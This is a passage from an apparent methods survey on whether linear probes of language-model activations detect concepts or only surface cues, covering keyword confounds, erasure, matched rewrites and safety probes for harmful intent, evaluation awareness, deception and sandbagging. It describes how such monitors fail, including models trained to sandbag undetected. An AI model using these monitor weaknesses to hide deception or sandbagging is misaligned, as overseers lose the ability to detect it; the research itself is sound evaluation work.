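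In models that read only forwards, Cao and colleagues avoid the blank by taking the activation of the token just before the word. This activation can't contain information about the word except what the model can guess. This method keeps the text natural but loses the context after the word. They also do the reverse, keeping the word and removing its context by making each token attend only to itself. For an illness probe, that would provide a keyword-only baseline at every layer.

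### Regressing out or erasing the keyword

The next method removes the keyword's effect from the activations instead of changing the texts. The simplest version fits a regression that predicts each activation from whether the note contains a keyword, subtracts the prediction, and trains a new probe on what remains.

This also removes part of the concept. In the clinic, 87.5% of notes with a keyword and 25% of those without one are about ill patients. The average activations of the two groups therefore differ by n + 0.625c, and the regression attributes this whole difference to the keyword. Subtracting it reduces the average difference between ill and healthy patients from c + 0.6n to 0.625c, which removes the keyword's contribution but also 37.5% of the shift due to illness. In general, the share of the concept's shift that is lost equals the square of the correlation between keyword and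 concept, so a perfect correlation leaves none of it.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used regression in that situation in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They examined the claim that models represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. As is usual in such studies, they took each type of reasoning from a different benchmark, using 250 questions from each. A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. After they regressed out the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%.

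Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the entire separation. But the benchmark determines the reasoning label, so regressing out the benchmark makes the average activation nearly the same for all three types of reasoning. When the class averages are equal, the best logistic regression gives the activations zero weight. Accuracy would therefore have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types perfectly. They acknowledge that their regression may remove genuine signal, and leave a version without the benchmark indicator to future work.

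The paper's option-count test doesn't support the conclusion either. One benchmark has two options per question and the other two have four, so a classifier given only the number of options should be correct about two thirds of the time. The paper reports 33.3% and describes this as evidence that the option count is easy to exploit, but 33.3% is chance accuracy for three benchmarks. The probe also remained almost perfect on the two benchmarks with four options.

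The study shows that its data can't separate reasoning type from format, which is a serious problem for any study built the same way. Regression can't solve it, because the data contain no deductive questions in the abductive benchmark's format and no abductive questions in the deductive benchmark's format. Researchers need questions that differ in reasoning type within one benchmark, as Sahoo and colleagues suggest.

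A more elaborate method, null-space projection, trains a probe for the unwanted attribute and removes the direction it finds from every activation, usually repeating both steps several times. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even under ideal conditions. Their key result concerns maximum-margin probes, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. On separable data, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution as training continues.

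Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents only the keyword and the second represents only illness. There are four training notes:

| Note | Activation | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword, ill | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Keyword, healthy | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| No keyword, healthy | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| No keyword, ill | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate alone separates the notes with a keyword from those without one, with a margin of 1, so adding the second coordinate can't make a keyword probe more accurate. But in each of the two notes closest to the boundary, the first and the third, the keyword and illness are either both present or both absent. Giving both coordinates equal weight therefore moves these notes further from the boundary and increases the margin to 1.41, so the maximum-margin probe has w = (1, 1).

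The last column shows the result of projecting out that direction. An ill patient's note with a keyword and a healthy patient's note without one now have identical activations, although illness could be read perfectly from the activations before the projection. Kumar and colleagues also prove that repeated projections can eventually remove everything. In their experiments, the method removed more of the useful information as the correlation increased, until the main classifier did no better than chance.

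It is safer to estimate the keyword's effect separately among ill and healthy patients, which holds illness constant. This requires notes with and without the keyword for each group.

### Matched rewrites

Each of these methods either compares different texts or alters the activations in a way that may damage the concept. A matched rewrite instead changes only the keyword in a text. For example, "High fever since Sunday" might become "Temperature of 39.5 since Sunday". If the probe's score drops sharply, the probe relies on the word. A rewrite can also keep the word and change the concept, as in "The fever has gone since Sunday", in which case the score should drop.

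Both versions have to be in the same set, either training or test, which may not have been the case for the matched negatives in Agarwal's benchmark. Changing one attribute without changing another is a larger difficulty.

The most thorough use of rewrites so far is by Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. Klein starts with a short proof that AUC can't detect reliance on a nuisance attribute. Let T be 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones, and let N be 1 if the nuisance attribute is present and 0 otherwise. Compare two scores:

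s₁ = T

s₂ = T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1

Under s₂, every positive text scores at least 1 and every negative text scores at most α, which is less than 1. Both scores therefore have an AUC of 1, but only s₂ changes when someone adds the nuisance attribute. The keyword-first probe has α = 2, but its AUC in the clinic falls only to 0.97.

Klein then measured this effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with four combinations of target and nuisance.

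| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance edits accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 86 of 210 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Negation words | 834 of 1,427 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | First-person words | 736 of 1,083 |

Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits for an earlier dataset. For the biographies, a language model swapped pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. For the Amazon reviews, the model proposed paraphrases such as "fails" for "doesn't work", and each edit was checked against a word list to confirm that it had added or removed the nuisance.

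Two language models then judged every pair without being told which version was the original or what was supposed to have changed. Klein kept an edit only if both models found the same target, no other major change of meaning and no loss of fluency. Both also had to find that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where they had to find instead that the opinion was equally strong. Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms, to measure how far a score moves when nothing relevant changes.

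The main measure, nuisance sensitivity, is the average change in score when an edit flips the nuisance, divided by the average difference in score between the two target classes. A value of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means the nuisance moves the score as much as the target does. Since positive and negative changes can cancel, Klein also reports the average absolute change. Two further measures, the conflict AUC and leakage, need no edits. Leakage is how well the score predicts the nuisance among texts with the same target label.

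For each setting and model, Klein trained ten ordinary probes at each of seven layers, 70 in total. These included differences of class means and logistic regressions with various penalties. The training sets had a ρ of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Klein called a probe equivalent to the best one if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in their AUCs lay within ±0.01.

### Equal AUCs with different sensitivities

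The best AUCs at ρ = 0.9 were between 0.966 and 0.998. The table gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among the probes equivalent to the best one, with the number of such probes in brackets.

| Target / nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.54–0.83 (9) | 0.25–0.63 (8) |
| Occupation / gender | 0.09–0.42 (65) | 0.11–0.33 (61) |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.03–0.12 (45) | 0.02–0.11 (60) |
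| Sentiment / first person | 0.11–0.22 (27) | 0.06–0.25 (49) |

In three of the settings, probes with indistinguishable AUCs differ substantially in sensitivity, by a factor of more than four for gender in Qwen. The spread is smaller for service in Qwen, but rewriting only the opinion of the food moves even the least sensitive of the nine probes' scores more than halfway to the other class. Placebo edits typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

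A higher AUC doesn't reliably indicate a better probe, either. Among competitive probes, the rank correlation between AUC and nuisance sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. AUC is uninformative here because only 1% of pairs are conflict pairs at ρ = 0.9. Some service probes with an AUC within 0.01 of the best had a conflict AUC of 0.44.

The two Amazon settings can be compared because they draw on the same collection of reviews. When the training data correlated each nuisance with sentiment to the same degree, the median sensitivity was 0.12 to 0.17 for first-person words and 0.05 to 0.06 for negation. One might expect the opposite, because negation words appear in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%).

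This probably understates how much the probes relied on negation. Replacing "not good" with "bad" sharpens the opinion, which moves the score in the opposite direction and hides part of the effect. Compared with balanced training, correlated training raised the median sensitivity by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation and by 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person words. These ranges are much closer and support Klein's conclusion that probes rely on the nuisance because it correlates with the target in the training data, whether or not the two naturally occur together.

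### What balanced training changed

With balanced training, the sensitivity of the best probes was within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first-person words. On the restaurant reviews, it was still between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. The average absolute change there had a median of 0.25, so individual reviews moved in both directions even when the net effect was small. Klein's summary that balanced training "removes the systematic effect" is therefore slightly too strong.

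The formula for w predicts this remaining sensitivity when two attributes have similar directions. In these activations, the cosine between the service and food directions was 0.65 to 0.83. Klein used this geometry to predict the food sensitivity of difference-of-means probes trained on balanced data, with an average error of 0.11.

The restaurant reviews also show that a moderate correlation can cause problems. At ρ = 0.7, the correlation is 0.4, below the level at which Mueller and colleagues saw probes degrade, but the best service probes for Qwen still had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54.

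Klein gives the test set the same correlation as the training set, so at ρ = 0.9 a probe can use the opinion of the food, the nuisance, to help predict the opinion of the service. The best AUC for service in Qwen was 0.966 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.924 at ρ = 0.5. Because part of the 0.966 comes from the nuisance, the difference doesn't show that balanced training makes probes worse.

The biographies come close to the ideal case in Kumar and colleagues' proof. A probe trained on balanced data reaches an AUC of 0.995, so occupation alone nearly separates the classes. Probes trained on correlated data still rely on gender. The proof shows that this will happen under its assumptions, but not how strongly. Klein's results show how strongly the probes rely on gender, and that this depends on the layer and the fitting method as well as the data. The correlation is also realistic, since 85% of the surgeons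 in the dataset are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

### Choosing a probe by its conflict AUC

A researcher who can't balance the training data can still choose among the resulting probes. Klein compared two selection rules, one based on the highest AUC on development data and the other on the highest conflict AUC. The second rule requires nuisance labels for the development texts but no rewrites. A third option adds to the candidates probes from which Klein had erased the nuisance, using its average effect within each target class. Each cell gives the nuisance sensitivity on test data for Qwen and then Gemma, at ρ = 0.9.

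| Target / nuisance | Highest AUC | Highest conflict AUC | Highest conflict AUC, with erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service / food | 0.69, 0.41 | 0.54, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.11 |
| Occupation / gender | 0.22, 0.24 | 0.13, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| Sentiment / negation | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.04, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Sentiment / first person | 0.17, 0.10 | 0.11, 0.08 | 0.07, 0.04 |

Selecting ordinary probes by conflict AUC lowered AUC by at most 0.012 on average, and by 0.020 in the worst training sample. With the erased probes included, the average reduction was at most 0.007. The improvement is worth accepting this reduction, although the service probe for Qwen still moves a third of the way to the other class. Selecting for low leakage was less reliable and slightly increased sensitivity to negation.

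Erasure worked better here than Kumar and colleagues' analysis might suggest, probably because Klein held the target constant when estimating the nuisance's effect. Kumar and colleagues' proof is about directions found by a probe that can also use the target.

The loss in AUC isn't always small. In an additional test on toxic comments, the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When Klein used last-token activations from Qwen, selecting by conflict AUC reduced the sensitivity from 0.67 to 0.09 but lowered the AUC by 0.156. Part of such a loss is unavoidable, because a probe that stops using a predictive nuisance must do worse on data where the nuisance still predicts the target.

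### How far the edits can be trusted

Rewriting often failed on the toxic comments. Klein replaced one group's name with another's, but the judges accepted only 13% of these swaps in one direction and 29% in the other. Changing the group in a sentence about discrimination against a gay couple, for example, changes what the sentence claims. Klein therefore left this dataset out of the main results.

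Some of the accepted edits in the main settings are also wrong. On restaurant edits with human labels, filtering raised the share of correct pairs from 83% to 94%, but the judges also rejected half of the correct pairs. When Klein planted errors, both judges accepted at most 10% of those that reversed a review's opinion and up to 18% of those that made it stronger or weaker. Two other language models later rated between 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits as wrong, so the negation figures are the least certain.

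The filter matters most for the restaurant reviews. The sensitivities of the best Qwen probes ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on accepted edits and from 0.61 to 1.15 on all edits. The probes ranked in nearly the same order under every filter, so the comparisons between them are more reliable than the exact values.

Klein tested only linear probes on two models of similar size and examined one nuisance at a time. A probe that ignores gender may still respond to the length of a biography or the name of a hospital. An illness study would need a separate set of edits to rule out each nuisance, and people would need to check at least a sample of the edits.

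## What the controls showed for safety probes

A safety probe uses a model's activations to warn an operator about a harmful request, a lie, or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Researchers have tested these probes more rigorously than most, and the results seem to conflict. In some studies the probes perform far worse on new data, while in others they reach AUCs above 0.95 on datasets they weren't trained on.

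### High accuracy within a dataset, low accuracy outside it

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones in seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes used the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets.

They then trained probes on harmless Alpaca instructions and on malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three new datasets. Accuracy was 79% to 95% on the harmless Dolly dataset, but only 0% to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench, which contain malicious prompts.

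The within-dataset test was too easy to show what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier that saw only counts of words and short word sequences scored 84% to 100% on it, mostly above 95%. In the three models where Wang and colleagues compared layers, probes on first-layer activations already scored 94% to 98%.

### A moved threshold or a lost ranking

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so a probe's accuracy on them is the share of prompts that score above its threshold. That share can fall to zero when malicious prompts still score higher than benign ones but all fall below the threshold, or when the probe no longer separates the two. Suppose an illness probe flags every text that scores above 0, and that in its training notes, ill patients score about 4 and healthy ones about −4. If the ill senders of a set of text messages score −1 and the healthy ones −6,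 the probe misses every ill sender, although its AUC is 1 and a threshold of −3 would separate the two groups. If everyone scores −4, it also misses every ill sender, but no threshold would help.

Wang and colleagues report only accuracies here, but the results on Dolly make it possible to limit what the AUC could be. Let t be the share of malicious prompts the probe flags and f the share of harmless ones. A flagged malicious prompt always beats an unflagged harmless one, and an unflagged malicious prompt always loses to a flagged harmless one. Therefore

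t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

The table applies this to four of their 14 probes.

| Model and malicious training set | HarmBench flagged | Dolly flagged | Possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.00–0.90 |
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 20.8% | 0.13–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 14.0% | 0.25–0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 4.8% | 0.00–0.95 |

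The upper limit on the AUC is between 0.83 and 0.95 for all 14 probes, so a moved threshold can't be the whole explanation. Nine of the probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the malicious HarmBench prompts. The ranking got worse, but these figures don't show by how much, and they apply only to comparisons with Dolly. The probes almost never flagged Alpaca prompts, so the AUC of HarmBench against Alpaca could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1.

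The format of the prompts may explain both kinds of error. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most prompts in Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench are instructions. A probe could therefore separate its training classes by detecting questions. It would then classify malicious instructions as safe and flag some harmless questions in Dolly. This is an inference from the datasets, and a text-only classifier for questions could test it.

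In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) measured how well linear directions ranked HarmBench prompts above Alpaca prompts. He fitted the directions to 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 Alpaca prompts in 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each coordinate he took the maximum activation over the prompt's tokens, and he chose the layer using separate prompts from the same two datasets. The table gives the average AUC over the 12 models.

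| Malicious prompts | Against Alpaca | Against XSTest's safe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, new prompts | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The ranking thus held on HarmBench. The comparison with Wang and colleagues is still loose, because the two studies used different models, layers, pooling rules and training prompts. But the HarmBench result shows that a probe trained on one malicious dataset can rank another correctly, which accuracy on a single class could not have shown.

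A probe can have a high AUC and still miss many malicious prompts when few false alarms are allowed. Llorente-Saguer's best method had an average AUC of 0.982 over all the test prompts. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts, it detected 80% of the malicious ones. The plain difference of means had almost the same AUC, 0.975, but detected only 71%. When he applied the direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, the AUC was 0.922 and 18% of malicious prompts were detected. The instruction-tuned version's own direction had an AUC of 0.979 and detected 75%. These percentages are imprecise because 1% of 750 harmless prompts is only seven or eight, but the drop for Gemma-3 is too large to be chance.

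### Removing the harmful words

To find out what their probes detected, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something harmless, keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts, even though they were harmless. GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, and the share flagged fell to between 0% and 17%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes respond to the phrasing of instructions.

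One such cue may be final punctuation. Every AdvBench prompt in Llorente-Saguer's copy ended in a full stop, compared with 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts, so a classifier that used only final punctuation had an AUC above 0.99. He removed final punctuation before fitting anything. A rewrite that keeps a sentence's structure would normally keep its full stop. Punctuation can't explain everything, though, because none of his HarmBench prompts ended in a full stop, and Wang and colleagues' probes flagged most of the cleaned HarmBench prompts too.

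The cleaned prompts are good evidence that the probes gave too much weight to format, but weaker evidence that they ignored harm altogether. A probe could flag both "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" while scoring the first much higher, and only an AUC between the original and cleaned prompts would show this. The rephrasing also needs a control, in which the harmful originals are rephrased too. If the probes also fail to flag those, the rephrasing has moved every prompt out of the region they flag.

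*The Illusion of Intent*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, goes further and describes probes for malicious intent as sophisticated keyword counters. According to its abstract, removing highly predictive words lowered the AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. This suggests that the perfect score depended on those words. But a probe with no useful information left would have an AUC of about 0.5, and an AUC below 0.10 means that the probe usually scored benign inputs as more malicious than malicious ones.

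The removal itself could cause this reversal. Suppose the predictive words add 6 points to a malicious prompt's score, and the remaining text scores 2 points below the average harmless prompt, perhaps because it is a short fragment. If scores within each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, malicious prompts average 4 points above harmless ones before the removal, for an AUC of 0.998, and 2 points below them afterward, for an AUC of 0.08. Deleting a similar number of words from the harmless prompts would show how much of the change comes from deletion alone.

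Removing words, like masking them, can make the labels wrong. For example, "How to make a" is no longer a malicious prompt. A second test in *The Illusion of Intent* avoids this by comparing harmless and malicious prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. The standard probes showed weaknesses on this test too. In a small pilot study, training on such pairs made the probes considerably more robust, which would be expected if the original training data was part of the problem.

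### Prompts whose words point the wrong way

Wang and colleagues' probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, such as the one about killing a Python process. Llorente-Saguer reported AUCs of 0.975 to 0.998 for separating malicious prompts from the same safe prompts. The two results are compatible because safe prompts can score above a threshold set on ordinary Alpaca instructions and still score below nearly all the malicious prompts.

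Llorente-Saguer's test is also easier than it sounds, because the XSTest prompts are mostly questions and the malicious prompts he compares them with, which come from other datasets, are mostly instructions. His dataset table shows that he removed no final punctuation from the XSTest prompts, which is odd for a set of questions and may mean that the punctuation remained as a cue. Tsatsos compared XSTest's safe prompts with its unsafe ones, which use the same alarming words, and his probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC. This comparison better tests how well probes handle alarming vocabulary, although Tsatsos's probes had an advantage over Llorente-Saguer's because their training data included other types of XSTest prompt.

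Some of the best evidence that probes can detect more than vocabulary comes from a study outside safety. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) studied what a request requires of an AI agent that can use tools. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, as a booking does. They trained a probe for each of these three labels on 1,600 requests, using the last token of the prompt.

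They then tested the probes on 220 requests with misleading wording, each aimed at one of the questions. In one example, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests a need to check live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The table gives accuracies for probes on Llama-3.1-8B and for the best of three text-only classifiers, which used word counts, word and character sequences, or sentence embeddings.

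| Question | Requests | Best text-only classifier | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside information needed? | 77 | 65% | 73% |
| Processing needed? | 70 | 56% | 67% |
| Changes something in the world? | 73 | 79% | 97% |
| All three | 220 | 62% | 79% |

The overall lead of 17 points is much too large to be chance, and it is more convincing than a lead over word counts alone because one of the baselines used sentence embeddings. But the probe had a clear lead on only one of the three questions. On outside information, it was right on only six more requests than the best text-only classifier, and on processing on only eight more, so either lead could be luck. Its clear lead was on changes in the world, the label that is closest to a keyword label. Choo and colleagues' labelling rule for that question depends only on the verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as no change even if the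 user plans to book one.

The misleading wording also made the probes less accurate. In the four models tested, they got all three answers right for 92–95% of ordinary requests but only 58–62% of misleading ones. The text-only classifiers' scores fell from 83–86% to 36–39%. GPT-5 wrote the misleading requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 checked them by predicting the labels itself. That check may have favoured requests that are easy for language models, which would help a probe on a language model more than a word-counting classifier.

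### Why a random direction is easy to beat

Many probing studies compare their probe with a random direction in activation space. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* does this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested or talking to an ordinary user. Random directions had an AUC of about 0.5 at every layer, while the probe exceeded 0.7 at each model's best layer. The paper takes this as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

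However, random directions average an AUC of 0.5 on any two sets of texts, given enough draws, because each direction is as likely to be drawn as its opposite. If one has an AUC of 0.8, the other has 0.2. The average would be 0.5 even if the texts differed so much that a word counter could separate them perfectly, so only the spread around 0.5 is informative.

The spread is small because the space has many dimensions, regardless of the concept. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d, which is 1/64 when d is 4,096. Suppose activations vary equally in all directions and two classes differ by 4 standard deviations along the best direction, which gives an AUC of 0.998. Along a typical random direction, the classes then differ by 4/64, or about 0.06, standard deviations, and the AUC is at most about 0.52. The calculation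 is the same whether the classes differ in illness, in length, or only in the word "fever", so a probe that detected any of these would easily beat a random direction.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so random directions can do better than this. Llorente-Saguer tested one random direction per model and found AUCs between 0.54 and 0.74, after reversing the sign whenever the AUC was below 0.5. An AUC of 0.7 is therefore less impressive than the average of 0.5 suggests, at least when the sign can be chosen after seeing the result.

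A better control is to fit directions by the same method to other labels. Tsatsos built 38 such directions from labels unrelated to safety, to judge whether further training had rotated the safety direction unusually far. The study of evaluation awareness could use directions built from pairs of prompts that differ in formality, length or topic, and apply them to the same test prompts. If several of these directions also scored above 0.7, the probe's score would not be evidence of evaluation awareness.

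### Separating two sources and ranking within one

That control matters because the test prompts came from different sources. The evaluation prompts were from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to say something false, and the ordinary ones were from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* acknowledges that the two sets differ in topic, style and length, but argues that these differences are unlikely to dominate because the direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that match in all three and differ only in wording such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator".

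Matched pairs keep the direction from being fitted to topic or length, but they do not make the test fair. The direction can still respond to a topic it was not fitted to, and MASK and WildChat differ in many ways. The results for Nemotron3-49B suggest this happened. When the probe's scores were averaged over tokens, its AUC in the middle layers was about 0.3, and a threshold set on two other benchmarks, arithmetic problems and trick questions, sorted MASK and WildChat the wrong way round. A direction that measured evaluation awareness in general should put all three benchmarks on the same side of WildChat.

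The study also compared prompts within MASK. A language model, GPT-5.4, rated each response from 0 to 3 for whether it showed awareness of a test. Across all models and layers, the rank correlation between this rating and the probe's score stayed below 0.19. This is compatible with an AUC above 0.7, which measures how well the probe separates MASK from WildChat. Every MASK prompt is an evaluation prompt, so a probe could separate the two datasets perfectly and still rank the prompts within MASK at random. A model's responses also need not reveal what it represents about being tested.

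The correlation looks weaker than it is because so few responses got a score above 0. If a share p of responses did, and one ignores differences among them, then

correlation = √(3p(1 − p)) × (2 × AUC − 1)

where the AUC measures how well the probe separates the responses scored above 0 from the rest. In Qwen3-32B, p was 5.3%, so even a perfect probe would have a correlation of only 0.39. The highest observed value, 0.188, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74, assuming the correlation counts each response separately. For Nemotron, with 0.17% of responses above 0, the maximum possible correlation is 0.07.

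Much of that 0.74 AUC may be luck, because 0.188 is the highest correlation over all layers. Random directions, selected the same way, reached 0.134, or an AUC of 0.67, and did better than the probe in four of the six models. They are a useful control here because they show how high a correlation selection alone can produce.

### Detecting a lie or an instruction to lie

Probes for deception have a similar problem with the prompts used to produce it. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. One dataset consists of 1,000 factual questions, each asked once with a system prompt calling for an honest answer and once with one calling for a false answer. Probes on the last token of the response had AUCs of at least 0.998, while a TF-IDF classifier scored between 0.48 and 0.56.

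This gap is weaker evidence than it seems. The two conditions differ only in the system prompt, so a classifier given the system prompt could separate them perfectly. Judging by its scores, the TF-IDF classifier was given only the responses, whereas the last token's activation can depend on all the earlier text, including the system prompt. Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers to avoid this problem, but later layers can contain the same information.

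A further comparison suggests that the probes detect the instruction to lie. In 29% to 41% of the cases where the system prompt asked for a lie, the model answered correctly anyway. Kumar computed the AUC separately for these correct answers and for successful lies in the 4B and 27B models, and it was between 0.998 and 1.000 in every case. A probe for false answers should have scored the two groups differently. Kumar notes that the result fits both an intention to deceive and a simple reaction to the prompt, and the data can't distinguish the two.

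*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, also from ICML 2026, tests this directly. When probes for sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias could no longer use text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts or the model's written reasoning, their AUC fell by 8 to 38 points. The study also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on the unfiltered data, and the AUC for sandbagging was 0.51, compared with 0.89.

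An AUC of 0.51 means that the probe failed. The training may have moved the relevant direction, or the trained model may give worse answers without representing that it is holding back, which would leave nothing to detect. Fitting a new probe to the trained model would help to distinguish between these explanations.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for three deception datasets. It applies a probe trained on a source dataset to each, then trains a new probe on the target data using only the 100 directions in which the activations vary most.

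| Target | Probe from the source data | Probe trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, reporting | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The paper concludes that the information is present and that the source probe uses the wrong direction. The new probes show that the two groups of responses are separable. It is less certain that deception separates them, because a probe trained on the target data can also learn any textual evidence in it. The result for sandbagging would be much stronger if it held after the kind of filtering that lowered the AUC in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*.

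Kumar found even larger transfer failures. The table gives AUCs for the 27B model on the factual questions, on role-play that calls for deception, and on MASK, where the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief.

| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

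Kumar attributes the failures to different kinds of deception occupying separate parts of the activation space, increasingly so in larger models. That fits the AUCs near 0.5 but not the 0.15, which means that the direction from the factual questions separates the MASK responses fairly well but scores honest responses higher than deceptive ones. The effect of model size is also irregular, since the AUC for this combination was 0.22 in the 4B model and 0.75 in the 12B model. A more likely cause is a property, such as the length or tone of the answer, that accompanies deception in one dataset and honesty in the other.

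Kumar's claim to have rejected the hypothesis of a single deception direction is only partly justified. The failures of transfer are good evidence against one direction for every kind of deception. Kumar's other main argument is that a probe restricted to one dimension had an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that dimension was the one in which the activations vary most, not the one that best separates the classes. The full linear probe also scores texts along a single direction, and its AUC was at least 0.998. Wang and colleagues' plots have the same limitation. They show malicious prompts close to their cleaned versions in the directions of greatest variance, but the two could still be far apart in a direction that the plots leave out.

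### Which disagreements are real

Studies disagree about whether probes do better than word counters mostly because they used different test sets. Wang and colleagues found little difference on datasets where both methods scored close to 100%, which left little room for one. Tsatsos chose texts on which word counters do badly, as did Choo and colleagues, and in both studies the probes did clearly better. The same probe can produce both results. Much of the disagreement over HarmBench likewise comes from whether studies measured accuracy at a fixed threshold or AUC, and from which harmless prompts they used.

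Researchers disagree about whether better training data would solve the problem. Wang and colleagues still conclude in the 2026 version, published in *Findings of ACL*, that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. They had earlier argued that this is inherent to probing, because logistic regression and a small neural network failed on the cleaned prompts, as their original probes had. But all three learned from the same data, in which format predicted the label, so changing the classifier could not have helped.

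Kumar changed the data instead. Probes trained on ordinary responses did much worse when the model answered in unusual styles, and in the 27B model they fell to chance. Kumar then added four styles to the training set, including pirate speech and poetry, and tested on four others, including slang and sarcasm. The average AUC on the new styles was 0.979 in the 4B model and 0.983 in the 27B model. Kumar is right that the original probes failed because of narrow training data, not a limit of linear probes. The experiment doesn't show that the improved probes detect lying, because every style probably still contained the contrast between honest and deceptive system prompts.

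Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that the probes failed because of their training data. When asked directly whether prompts were safe, three of the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The models could therefore tell these prompts apart even where the probes failed. However, the four datasets don't include the cleaned prompts, so the models might have relied on some of the same surface cues as the probes.

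We do not yet know whether a probe can detect deception or sandbagging that leaves no trace in the text. Probes reached AUCs near 1 on inputs that included the instruction to deceive, but 0.51 on models trained to sandbag without mentioning it. Answering the question would require training and testing a probe on several such models and comparing it with text-only classifiers given all the text the model had, including the system prompt.

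## A complete audit with numbers

Suppose a team modifies a language model and claims that the change improved the model's representation of illness. As evidence, it reports that a probe's AUC against keyword labels rose from 0.95 to 0.98. The team is invented, and all numbers in this audit are illustrative except those from named studies. The test set is the 1,000 clinic notes. A keyword appears in 350 of the 500 notes for ill patients and 50 of the 500 notes for healthy patients.

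The following rule generates the probe's scores. K is 1 if a note contains a keyword and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 otherwise.

score before = 2.0K + 0.6C + noise

score after = 2.5K + 0.6C + noise

The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each note keeps the same noise value in both versions. The modification therefore strengthened the keyword but not illness. A real auditor would see only the scores, but here we can check whether the audit's conclusion is correct.

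### Replacing the labels and splitting the pairs

The auditor checks the keyword labels first. If their errors were random, the probe could score at most 0.81. The reported score is 0.95, so the probe may be tracking the keywords.

Next, the auditor recomputes the AUC against concept labels, overall and for each of the four kinds of pair. The difference between two notes' scores has a standard deviation of √2, so the expected AUC for one kind of pair is Φ(d/√2). Here d is the ill patient's average score minus the healthy patient's, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In a conflict pair before the modification, the average scores are 0.6 for the ill patient's note and 2.0 for the healthy patient's, so d is −1.4 and the AUC is 0.16.

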